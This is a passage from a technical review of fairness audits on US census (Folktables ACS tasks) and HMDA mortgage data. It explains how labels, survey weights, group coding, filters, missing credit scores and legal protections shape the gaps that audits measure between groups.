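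The label records enrollment in public insurance, which differs from need. A seriously ill person without insurance and a healthy student on a parent's private plan both have negative labels. Enrollment also differs from eligibility, because some people who qualify never sign up, and states set different rules. The task's $30,000 limit applies to a person's own income, whereas Medicaid usually considers household income, so the data include people with no earnings who would not qualify because their spouses earn too much.

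A prediction that someone has public insurance is not clearly good or bad for that person. Models trained on the national data predict public coverage more often for Black people than for white people. That could mean that Black people on low incomes have better access to public insurance, or that fewer of them get private insurance through an employer or relative. Fairness software usually requires treating the positive label as favorable, which would make Black people the favored group.

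Whether a false positive is a problem depends on how the prediction is used. A state agency trying to find people who qualify for Medicaid but haven't enrolled would look for people who resemble enrollees but have no coverage, and an audit would count those people as false positives. An agency forecasting its costs would want to avoid the same errors.

Researchers can still use the public-coverage task to test whether a corrective method shrinks a given gap, and to show how much a gap depends on the evaluation method. Researchers have evaluated the same predictions from one public-coverage model in 28 ways and got different gaps. But a gap on this task can't show that anyone was wrongly denied insurance.

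### Differences between states

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome separately in each state and applied the three corrective methods. They measured the gap here as the white selection rate minus the Black selection rate. LFR reduced the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. A researcher who tested a method in a single state could therefore recommend or dismiss it depending on which state they chose.

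They also compared one model for the whole country with separate models for each state, pooling the state results into a national figure.

| Correction | National model: accuracy | National model: gap in points | State models: accuracy | State models: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

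State models were more accurate in every row, probably because ACSIncome doesn't record which state a person lives in, so a national model can't fully adjust for local wages. LFR performed poorly on the national model, where it lowered accuracy by 3 points and reduced the gap by 1.1 points.

The −0.6 in the last row shows that equal selection rates within every state don't guarantee equal rates nationally. Suppose a model selects 50% of both groups in one state and 30% of both in another. If 60% of Black people and 40% of white people live in the first state, the national rates are 42% and 38%, a gap of 4 points in favor of Black people. An auditor has to decide whether parity should hold in each state or in the country as a whole, and the relevant law or policy may not specify which.

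Moving a model between states is even riskier. Ding and colleagues trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between groups could each go up or down. Models corrected to equalize selection rates in the training state often failed to do so elsewhere. Threshold adjustment, for example, uses the training state's score distributions to set a threshold for each group that selects the same share of both. In a state where scores are distributed differently, those thresholds select different shares.

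Two audits can use the same task, year and type of model and still report gaps between groups that differ by a factor of two. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the 2018 California version of ACSIncome with boosted trees and reports a demographic parity difference of 35.3 points, against 17.7 in the national data of Ding and colleagues. The California figure is the largest difference between any two of five racial and ethnic groups, including Hispanic people, who make up about a third of the records. The national figure compares only white and Black people. Because both the place and the choice of groups changed, comparing the two figures doesn't separate their effects. The type of model made less difference, with gaps between 31.8 and 36.1 points across four types trained on the California data.

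### Changes over time

Results varied less by year than by place in the period Ding and colleagues studied. They trained models on national ACSIncome data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between white and Black people stayed almost constant. Models corrected to equalize selection rates in 2014 still equalized them in 2018. This is encouraging for anyone relying on an old audit, though the test covers only four years of steady economic growth.

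They also compared their reconstruction of Adult with ACSIncome, using boosted trees on both.

| Data | Accuracy | White true positive rate | Black true positive rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed Adult, 1994 | 86.4% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 80.8% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 |

In 2018 the model correctly identified 51.7% of the Black people who earned more than $50,000 and 66.5% of the white people who did. Ding and colleagues use this gap to dispute the idea that larger and more recent datasets will remove disparities. IBM had reported a tenfold reduction in errors for dark-skinned women after collecting more diverse photographs for its facial recognition model. A photograph contains enough information to identify the face, so better training data can in principle bring errors close to zero for everyone. Ten facts about a person don't determine their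 income, so some errors will remain however many records the model is trained on. Researchers still have to decide how to distribute those errors across groups.

That argument holds, but the table can't show that the disparity grew between 1994 and 2018, because the two rows come from different surveys. The $50,000 cutoff also fell from the 76th percentile in 1994 to about the 63rd in the 2018 data, and the same paper shows that moving the cutoff changes the gap.

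The 1994 estimate is also imprecise. About a tenth of the people in Adult are Black, and 12% of those earn more than $50,000. If the test set had 13,755 records, as it did in the experiments with different income cutoffs, only about 160 of them would be Black people earning more than $50,000. The margin of error on the 11.5-point gap would then be about 8 points, more than twice the difference between the two years.

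### Inflation and newer survey years

Consumer prices in the US rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 in 1994 had the buying power of about $85,000 in 2018. ACSIncome kept Adult's $50,000 cutoff, which makes the two datasets look comparable, but the cutoff now marks an ordinary income instead of a high one. Its meaning will keep changing as researchers add newer years.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) replaces the fixed cutoff with the median income in each person's state and year. It covers the ten most populous states and the four most recent survey years then available, giving 40 datasets each for income and employment. A median cutoff adjusts for inflation and local wages, but the researcher still has to decide whose median to use, as the fall from $36,000 to $22,500 in the California sample shows.

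An audit can also drop the income cutoff. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income and compares the whole distribution of predictions between groups. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the results are harder to compare with those of audits that report selection rates.

Most researchers still use the original setup. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* keeps the $50,000 cutoff and the 2018 data, and *Fair Regression* uses 2018 data from California. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also defines ACSIncome with the $50,000 cutoff and uses all five tasks. Keeping the setup fixed makes it easier to compare methods across papers, but claims about current incomes may rest on eight-year-old data.

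### Survey weights

The microdata are a sample, and some kinds of people are more likely than others to be in it. The Census Bureau therefore gives each record a weight and, according to *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023), recommends using the weights to produce statistics for the full population. If wᵢ is a person's weight and ŷᵢ is 1 when the model's prediction is positive, the weighted selection rate of a group is

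Σ wᵢŷᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a group has two respondents, one representing 50 people and the other 150, and the model gives only the first a positive prediction. The unweighted selection rate is 50% and the weighted rate is 25%.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) notes that Folktables ignores these weights. The one exception is that some Folktables tasks drop records with a weight below 1. Many later papers also ignore the weights, and *Fair Regression* states that it doesn't use them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), which applies causal analysis to ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, warns that its estimates may not represent the underlying populations because it doesn't use the weights.

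Ceross and Zhu show that weighting can reverse a conclusion. They trained an employment model on 2013 data and tested it on data from 2014–2019 and 2021–2024, skipping 2020 because the Census Bureau didn't release its standard one-year estimates. In 29 states, they compared the original model with one they updated on a fixed schedule. They measured the false positive rate, which here is the share of people not at work whom the model predicts to be employed. For each year, they calculated the size of the gap in this rate between Black and white people under each model and subtracted the original model's gap from the updated model's. They then averaged the differences over years and states.

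Updating the model reduced the gap by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally but increased it by 0.53 points with survey weights, although the predictions were identical. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both calculations, by 0.56 points unweighted and 1.06 points weighted, even though the unweighted gap shrank. Ceross and Zhu don't present these small changes as national estimates, because they capped the number of records per state. The changes matter most when judging whether an update made a model fairer, since that depends on whether the gap shrank or grew.

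Ignoring the survey design also makes results look more precise than they are. The Census Bureau supplies replicate weights, alternative sets of weights for the same records. Researchers recalculate a statistic with each set and use the spread of the results to estimate its uncertainty. Folktables also omits these weights and treats people in the same household as unrelated records. Members of a household often share an insurance plan, so a thousand people from 400 households provide less information about coverage than a thousand people from separate households. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in research on US health surveys, where ignoring the survey design leads to biased estimates, understated uncertainty and fairness results that don't reflect the population.

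Ding and colleagues intended their tasks for testing methods, not for studying inequality itself. The missing survey weights matter little for testing methods, but an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about Americans in general needs them and can get them from the original survey files.

### Data from other countries

Ding and colleagues describe their data as entirely US-centric and say that fairness research still lacks a richer set of international datasets. Legast and colleagues searched for recent European data and found one dataset, about Portuguese schools, which suggests that the gap is hard to fill. The public insurance task would transfer worst to other countries, because its label depends on the American mix of public and private coverage and would be the same for everyone in a country with universal public insurance.

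## Mortgage application records and what they leave out

Unlike most credit files, HMDA data cover the people whom lenders refused as well as those who got a loan. They also record real decisions, which census surveys don't. Researchers have recently begun using them to study how language models behave as underwriters. The records are limited, however, because the public file omits credit scores and doesn't show whether borrowers repaid.

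### Who has to report

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975 to show whether lenders were serving the communities around them. At first, lenders disclosed only totals by neighborhood. Records of individual applications, with the applicant's race, sex and income, start in 1990.

Mortgage application data cover rural lending poorly because of the rules on which lenders must report. A lender generally has to report if it has an office in a metropolitan area and made at least 25 ordinary mortgages in each of the previous two years. A separate test applies to home equity lines of credit. The smallest banks are exempt, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules, set the asset threshold for 2026 at $59 million.

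Coverage may shrink further. In March 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* directed the bureau to consider raising the asset threshold for banks with less than $100 billion in assets and excluding inquiries from the data. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026), the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked for a higher loan threshold and an end to quarterly reporting, while the NCRC, a coalition of community groups, wants to keep the current collection. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, reviewed the mortgage rules on the bureau's July 2026 agenda, none of which concerns HMDA. However, that agenda was current only to January, before the order, so it is weak evidence about the bureau's plans. The existing rules still apply to data that lenders collect in 2026.

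The measured gap between groups could change without any change in lending if small banks stopped reporting or if inquiries were excluded. Small banks' applicants would no longer appear in the data. Excluding inquiries could remove some early refusals, depending on how the bureau distinguished an inquiry from an application.

### What a record contains

Each row in a mortgage application file is one application, or one loan that a lender bought from another lender. The national file for 2023 has about 10 million rows and 99 columns (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026, *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*). The columns include the lender, the census tract, the amount and purpose of the loan, the applicant's income and what the lender did with the application. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*,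 released a toolkit that makes these files easier to use.

A rule that took effect with the 2018 data added many of the financial fields an auditor would want, but the bureau withholds some of them from the public to protect applicants' privacy.

| Information | Public file up to 2017 | Public file since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's age | Absent | In ranges |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Absent | In ranges, with whole percentages from 36 to 49 |
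| Loan-to-value ratio | Absent | Present |
| Interest rate | Only a spread, for high-priced loans | Present for loans made |
| Credit score | Absent | Collected but withheld |
| Recommendation of the underwriting software | Absent | Collected but withheld |
| Repayment | Absent | Absent |

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, and the loan-to-value ratio compares the loan with the price of the home. Lenders weigh both heavily in their decisions, so audits of 2017 and 2019 data can adjust for very different factors.

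A 2018 law excuses many low-volume banks from reporting the newer fields, and those banks' records contain the word "Exempt" instead of a value. An auditor who drops incomplete rows may therefore remove these banks from the data.

Lenders report the interest rate only for loans they made, so Rathod and colleagues left it out. Requiring it would have removed every denied application. If an auditor instead filled in the missing rates, a model could learn that the filled-in value means denial, and would then look almost perfectly accurate.

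### How the records code race, ethnicity, sex and age

Race and ethnicity are separate questions on mortgage applications. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) lists five broad race categories (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, and White) and finer ones such as Filipino and Samoan. The ethnicity categories are Hispanic or Latino, with subcategories such as Mexican and Cuban, and not Hispanic or Latino. Applicants can choose several codes for each question, and co-applicants answer the same questions.

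Someone who applies by mail, phone or internet can leave the demographic questions blank, but in a face-to-face application the lender has to fill in any missing answer from the person's appearance or surname. Lenders use the code "not applicable" for applicants that are companies and for many loans they bought from other lenders.

The public file also has derived fields, which reduce these answers to one race, one ethnicity and one sex per application. Most audits since 2018 could use either the raw or the derived fields, and the two can put the same application in different groups.

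- In the derived race field, a person who reports White and one other race counts as a member of the other race. An auditor who reads only the first race code may count the same person as White.
- "Joint" in the race field means that one applicant is White and the other is not. In the sex field it means a man and a woman applying together.
- Derived race ignores ethnicity, so its White group includes Hispanic people who identify as White.

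The joint category matters most for sex, because many mortgage applicants are couples. An audit that compares "Male" with "Female" in the derived field covers only people who applied alone or with someone of the same sex. An auditor who used the first applicant's sex instead would count a man and a woman applying together as male whenever the man was listed first.

Public data give applicants' ages in ranges, such as 25–34 and 55–64, with a separate field for whether the applicant is over 62. US credit law gives special protection to people aged 62 and over, and the 55–64 range alone doesn't show which applicants have reached that age.

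### The lender's decision as the label

Most audits of HMDA data use the lender's own decision as the label, so a model can pass the audit by copying biased decisions, or fail it even though it treats the groups alike.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay. Lenders approve all 800 in group A but only 600 of the 800 in group B, and they deny everyone else. If an audit uses these decisions as the correct labels, a model that copies them exactly has an equalized odds difference of zero. A second model treats the groups alike, approving every applicant who would repay and no others. In group B, it approves 200 of the 400 people whom lenders denied, so its false positive rate is 50%, against 0% in group A, and its equalized odds difference is 50 points.

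A corrective method that aimed for equalized odds would push the fair model toward the copy. The demographic parity difference would rank the two models correctly here, at 20 points for the copy and zero for the fair model, but only because the groups are equally creditworthy. If they weren't, the measure would also reflect the difference in their finances.

Some papers fill in missing repayment outcomes by assumption. Samad and colleagues use 2021 data to compare types of model, and they assume that everyone whom lenders approved would repay and everyone whom lenders denied would default. They can then treat a predicted denial as a predicted default and estimate the value of a loan portfolio for a hypothetical lender with $1 billion to lend. The assumption also rules out discrimination in the original decisions, since it makes every denial correct. Their financial findings depend on this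 assumption, unlike their findings about which models disagree with lenders.

### Default as the label

Repayment is a better label for judging credit decisions, and researchers can get it by linking HMDA records to another source. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes data on individual loans that includes the borrower's credit score, the loan terms and the monthly payment record, but not race or sex. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) linked the two sources for loans made in 2018, found 16,250 matches, and kept the 9,195 with a borrower recorded as female or male.

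That last filter probably removed most couples from the sample, since the remaining loans have an average of 1.16 borrowers each.

A loan counts as a default if the borrower was ever 90 days or more behind on payments. About 93.1% of women and 93.2% of men did not default, and their average credit scores were about 743 and 744. Women had lower incomes ($88,000 against $131,000) and smaller loans. A default rate of nearly 7% is high for people with such good credit. The pandemic may explain part of it, because many borrowers paused their payments in 2020 under federal relief programs. Some of these defaults would then reflect a temporary arrangement with the lender.

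Linking application records to Freddie Mac loan data brings back the selective labels problem, because Freddie Mac buys only loans that lenders have made and that meet its standards. The sample therefore has no denied applicants. Fang and colleagues treat borrowers whom their model considers risky as if a lender had rejected them, and measure how much each borrower's income, debt or other characteristics would have to change for the model to approve them. Women needed larger changes than men, even when the model approved both at equal rates.

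Those "rejected" women all had mortgages, and most of them had repaid. The uncorrected model was 71.9% accurate, while predicting that everyone would repay would have been about 93% accurate, because only about 7% of borrowers defaulted. Given these figures, at least 80% of the people the model rejected must have repaid. The result describes how this model ranks people who got mortgages, which may differ from how hard it is to get a loan for women whom lenders actually refused.

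Linked data can still help test whether lenders held one group to a stricter standard. If they did, the riskiest borrowers they accepted from that group should default less often than the riskiest they accepted from other groups. Most linked studies report only average default rates, which can hide this difference because they include many borrowers who were never close to being refused.

### The missing credit score

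A lender deciding on a mortgage looks at the applicant's credit score, debts, income, savings and employment, and the value of the home. The public Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) file includes income, property value, and the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios. HMDA also collects credit scores, but the public file omits them. It doesn't collect savings or employment history.

Suppose lenders deny 30% of applicants with low credit scores and 5% of those with high scores, whatever their race. If 20% of group A and 50% of group B have low scores, the groups' denial rates are 10% and 17.5%. An auditor without the scores would find a gap of 7.5 points and might blame the lenders.

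Adjusting for income removes only the part of the gap that income predicts. Popoola and Sheppard faced this limit when they applied their test of model reasoning, also used on German Credit, to 2024 HMDA data. The test pairs each applicant with a financially similar person of another race. Their definition of financial similarity includes the credit score, but the HMDA data lack it, so they matched on loan amount, income, property value, loan term and the two ratios. Two people who match on all six can still have credit scores 150 points apart.

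Models may also receive information about race through other columns. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) excludes the applicant's race from its models but includes the minority share of the neighborhood's population.

Adjusting for credit scores doesn't settle whether lending is fair, because scores depend on past access to credit and on family wealth, which helps people pay a bill during a bad month. With the adjustment, researchers can compare how lenders treat people with the same score, but they can't test whether scores predict default equally well for both groups.

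### Three estimates of the denial gap

The simplest estimate is the raw difference in denial rates. In the 2023 Chicago data that Rathod and colleagues prepared, lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of White applicants, a gap of 17.7 points. Black applicants had an average income of $99,000, compared with $139,000 for White applicants, and denial rates ranged from 35.3% in the lowest quarter of incomes to 15.1% in the highest. Part of the gap must therefore come from applicants' finances.

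For *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup, a US news organization, analyzed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, meaning loans without government insurance. To adjust for the public fields, they fitted a logistic regression with 17 factors, including income, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio. Lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than similar White applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

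The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and government-backed loans. The first objection is strong because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average, so leaving out the score almost certainly makes the adjusted gap too large. The second is weaker because government-backed loans have different approval standards, and including them would make applicants less comparable.

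Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo had access to the confidential fields. Their study, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), uses applications from 2018 and 2019 with credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These programs, such as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's, assess an application without seeing the applicant's race. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in denial rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

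Bhutta and his coauthors then used the software's recommendations to look for risk factors missing even from the confidential data. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favorable recommendation than White applicants who looked alike in the data. The software doesn't use race, so the difference must have come from other information in the application, which lenders could also see. They conclude that such factors explain at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

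For an older study, *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected even more information about each applicant, asking lenders for 38 extra variables. Lenders in Boston denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of White applicants in 1990. Accounting for the extra variables reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8.

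| Estimate | Data | Adjusted for | Gap in denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathod and colleagues | Chicago, 2023 | Nothing | 17.7 points, Black–White |
| The Markup | National, 2019 | 17 factors, no credit score | Black applicants 80% more likely |
| Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo | National, 2018–2019 | Credit score and other confidential fields | 1 to 2 points |
| Munnell and colleagues | Boston, 1990 | 38 extra variables | About 8 points, Black and Hispanic–White |

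The Markup's figure and the one from Bhutta and his coauthors look further apart than they are, because the first is relative and the second is absolute. If lenders deny 6% of White applicants, The Markup's "80% more likely" means a denial rate of 10.8%, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. At the same starting rate, the 1 to 2 point gap from Bhutta and his coauthors makes denial 17% to 33% more likely. The remaining difference is large, and the credit score is the most plausible reason for it.

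Of these, the confidential estimate best measures whether lenders recently treated similar applicants differently when deciding on their applications. It doesn't cover people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying, or differences in interest rates. The remaining gap can also be small when the raw gap is large, and the raw gap determines who gets to buy a home.

### Gaps within groups of similar applicants

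Rathod and colleagues used a different adjustment method. They sorted the Chicago applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, and compared denial rates within each cluster. The table covers the four clusters for which they list results for Black applicants. The last two columns come from the denial rates.

| Cluster | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | Gap in points | Approval ratio | Denial ratio |
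|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high debt | 76.8% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Small loan relative to home value | 20.3% | 44.8% | 24.5 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Highest income | 10.2% | 26.4% | 16.2 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| Upper-middle income | 9.0% | 25.0% | 16.0 | 0.82 | 2.8 |

The paper follows the four-fifths rule and counts an approval ratio below 0.8 as disparate impact. The first two clusters fail this test and the last two pass, although upper-middle-income Black applicants were almost three times as likely to be refused as White ones. The very-high-debt cluster has the lowest ratio but the smallest gap in percentage points, because lenders approved so few applicants of either race.

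In the second cluster, the gap is larger than the raw gap for the whole city. Rathod and colleagues read the gaps within clusters as discrimination that persists after controlling for finances, though they acknowledge that they have no credit scores. Loan purpose could also matter, because they didn't cluster on it. The average loan in this cluster is $116,000, and applicants would owe only 43% of the home's value, which suggests many home-improvement loans and refinancings. Lenders deny home-improvement loans much more often than purchase loans. If Black applicants in the cluster applied for them more often, some of the gap would come from the type of loan. The Markup avoided this problem by including only purchase loans.

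The same paper looked for combinations of traits that predict denial and found none that included race. Its method could hardly have found one about Black applicants, because it considered only combinations that cover at least 10% of all records, and denied Black applicants make up about 6%.

### How filters change the audit

Rathod and colleagues started with 204,100 records for the Chicago area and ended with 103,481. They removed 69,206 by keeping only loans that lenders made and applications that lenders denied. This excluded withdrawn and incomplete applications, approvals that the applicant turned down, and loans bought from other lenders. They dropped another 28,140 records because race, sex or ethnicity was unavailable, and about 3,300 more because income was missing or extreme.

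How an audit treats withdrawn and incomplete applications can double the gap in denial rates between groups. Suppose lenders make 700 loans to group A, deny 100 applications and record 200 as withdrawn or incomplete. For group B, the figures are 500, 150 and 350. As a share of all applications, the denial rates are 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 points. Without the withdrawn and incomplete applications, they are 12.5% and 23.1%, a gap of 10.6 points. Neither method is clearly right, because some people withdraw after finding a better offer and others withdraw because a loan officer told them they would be denied.

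Samad and colleagues define approval differently. They count any loan that a lender made or bought, and any approval that the applicant didn't take up. Including bought loans is questionable because the borrower never applied to the lender that bought the loan, and the same mortgage can appear twice, once when the first lender makes it and again when the second buys it. Records of bought loans also often lack the borrower's race, which may help explain why race is missing for 23.6% of the data in that study.

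Geography and year also matter. Atif and Giudici use 446,902 applications from New York State in 2017. Lenders declined 18.4% of these, compared with 23.9% in the Chicago file. The New York data predate the new financial fields, so Atif and Giudici's models don't include debt-to-income or loan-to-value ratios.

Researchers trained four types of model to predict mortgage denials and tested whether the prediction errors had the same distribution in a majority and a minority racial group. They rejected equality for all four. Each error is the distance between the predicted probability of denial and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If a model correctly gives everyone in a group a denial probability of p, the average error is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.255 when p is 15% and 0.42 when p is 30%. So two groups with different denial rates will usually fail the test even when the model's probabilities are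 right for both.

Atif and Giudici also describe two earlier studies of HMDA data whose results conflict. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was fairer than logistic regression. Babaei and colleagues (2025) found that the random forest looked fair across all loans together but that both models were unfair for large loans, so the result can depend on which loan sizes are included.

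### How the choice of groups changes the audit

Samad and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison because they evaluated the same five types of model with two codings of race. They assign anyone who reports Hispanic ethnicity to a Hispanic group, regardless of race, so their White group is non-Hispanic. They compare this White group first with Black applicants and then with all people of color. The positive label is denial, so the true positive rate is the share of lenders' denials that the model reproduces, and the false positive rate is the share of approved applicants whom the model would deny. All gaps are in percentage points.

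| Model | True positive gap, White–Black | True positive gap, White–people of color | False positive gap, White–Black | False positive gap, White–people of color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbors | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 11 | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Random forest | 24 | 17 | 43 | 21 |

Every gap is smaller with the broader group. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each field as independent evidence, changes most. It has the second-largest true positive gap in the White–Black comparison and no gap in the comparison using the broader group. A lender choosing a model by this measure would pick nearest neighbors under the White–Black coding and naive Bayes under the broader one.

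The likely reason is the makeup of the broader group. In the full 2021 file, Black applicants are about 29% of the people of color whose race is known, and Asian applicants are nearly as numerous. In Chicago in 2023, lenders denied 21.6% of Asian applicants, almost the same share as for White applicants.

Popoola and Sheppard's White/non-White split has the same weakness. It also seems to leave Hispanic people who identify as White in the White group, which raises that group's denial rate and shrinks the gap.

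Comparing Hispanic with non-Hispanic applicants has a similar problem, because the non-Hispanic comparison group includes Black applicants. In the Chicago cluster of people with small loans relative to home value, lenders denied 35.7% of Hispanic applicants and 22.0% of non-Hispanic ones. The approval ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Using White applicants, who had a 20.3% denial rate, as the comparison group lowers the ratio to 0.81. That White group includes some Hispanic people, and removing them would lower the ratio further, possibly below 0.8.

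Rathod and colleagues made 45 comparisons by race, ethnicity and sex within clusters and flagged ten, all by race. Seven of the ten involve groups of fewer than 130 people. For the ten comparisons by sex, they report an average approval ratio of 1.09 relative to men and conclude that there is no systematic gender gap. These ten comparisons cover five clusters, so each cluster must have had two groups besides men, presumably women and joint applicants. Couples often have two incomes, and their approvals could raise the average even if women applying alone did worse than men.

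## Which protected attributes are recorded, and how missing ones are inferred

The audits described so far compare people by sex, race, ethnicity or age, because those are the columns the files contain. The law also covers other attributes, such as religion and disability, which benchmark datasets almost never record. US lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their customers' race, because a federal regulation stops them from asking. Anyone auditing their models has to estimate race from names and addresses, which adds errors to the measured gaps between groups.

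### What the law protects

The main US law on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Two years later Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and having children, but applies only to housing, including mortgages. ECOA, which governs credit cards and car loans, doesn't list disability.

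The legal columns below come from a comparison by Simson and colleagues in *Lazy Data Practices*. Their US column combines the two statutes.

| Attribute | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | EU Charter | US lending law | Main datasets that record it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adult, ACS, HMDA, Taiwan |
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adult, ACS, HMDA |
| National origin | Yes | As nationality | Yes | Adult and ACS, as country or place of birth |
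| Age | – | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| Marital status | – | – | Yes | Adult, ACS, Taiwan |
| Public assistance income | – | – | Yes | ACS |
| Disability | – | Yes | Yes | ACS |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Sexual orientation | – | Yes | Yes | None |
| Property | Yes | Yes | – | German Credit, in broad classes |

The Universal Declaration's list ends with "other status", so an attribute with a dash in that column may still be covered. In the US column, sexual orientation depends on official interpretations of the word "sex", and a later administration can withdraw those interpretations.

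The EU Charter binds public bodies rather than lenders. EU directives have long banned discrimination by race and sex in services such as credit, but they banned discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bans discrimination in consumer credit on every ground the Charter lists, and member states were due to apply it from November 2026.

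### What researchers use

Simson and colleagues reviewed 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment and found 280 experiments on 36 tabular datasets. For 233 of these, the papers gave enough information to tell, or at least guess, which attribute the researchers had protected. No dataset had a column for religion, belief or opinion. Three had columns for disability or health, but none of the 233 experiments treated those columns as protected. Socioeconomic columns were more common, but few of the 233 experiments used them to define groups.

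Privacy law explains some of these absences. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US disability law limits what employers can ask about disability. The US census doesn't ask about religion, and mortgage disclosure rules don't require lenders to record it. Race is a poor substitute for religion because the US government has classified Middle Eastern and North African people as White. If a mortgage lender turned away Muslim applicants from those backgrounds, the denials would raise the White denial rate and slightly shrink the measured Black–White gap.

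Researchers neglect wealth for reasons other than privacy. Simson and colleagues point out that wealth is often the outcome a model predicts or one of its ordinary inputs, and that people tend to see it as earned. In credit, a borrower's property also affects whether the lender gets its money back, so requiring equal approval rates for rich and poor applicants would make little sense. But an auditor could still check whether poor applicants who would repay are approved as often as rich ones who would.

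The papers in the main sample predate nearly all use of Folktables, so the researchers also checked papers on fairness from two 2023 conferences. Adult was still the most popular dataset, with 13 uses out of about 64, followed by Folktables with 10. Isolated experiments covered disability, property and sexual orientation, and none covered religion.

### Attributes that census audits overlook

Auditors of the census tasks could examine disability, citizenship, veteran status and language spoken at home, because ACS microdata records all four. ACSEmployment and ACSPublicCoverage already include disability, citizenship and military service as model inputs, yet most audits of these tasks compare only race or sex. ACSIncome omits all three, so an auditor would have to add them from the survey file.

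Whether a task appears to have a gap can depend on which attribute is measured. On ACSEmployment, for example, Han and colleagues found almost no demographic parity difference between men and women. But according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19.1% of disabled people aged 16 and over were employed in 2018, compared with 65.9% of those without a disability. Some of that 47-point difference is due to age, since many disabled people are past retirement age, but a model that predicted employment accurately would still have a very large demographic parity gap between these groups.

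Some of these columns record groups that aren't legally protected. Veteran status is protected in some countries and industries but not by ECOA. Lenders may ask about immigration status, although they can't discriminate by national origin. An auditor who finds a gap by citizenship would therefore need to check how the lender used that information before calling the gap unlawful.

### Why lenders don't know their customers' race

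Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Lenders may offer a choice of titles such as Ms. and Mr. if the form makes clear that the title is optional. The ban doesn't cover age. For many kinds of credit, lenders can also ask about marital status, but only with the terms married, unmarried and separated, so their files don't distinguish single people from widows.

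The ban is meant to stop lenders from using protected attributes by keeping that information from them, but without it they also can't check their own decisions for bias.

Mortgages are the main exception, because the government requires lenders to collect race, ethnicity and sex. A lender can also ask for this information to run a "self-test" of its compliance. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that answering is optional, and that it may not hold an answer or a refusal against them. A self-test gives better data than guessing, but people who decline to answer may differ from those who don't.

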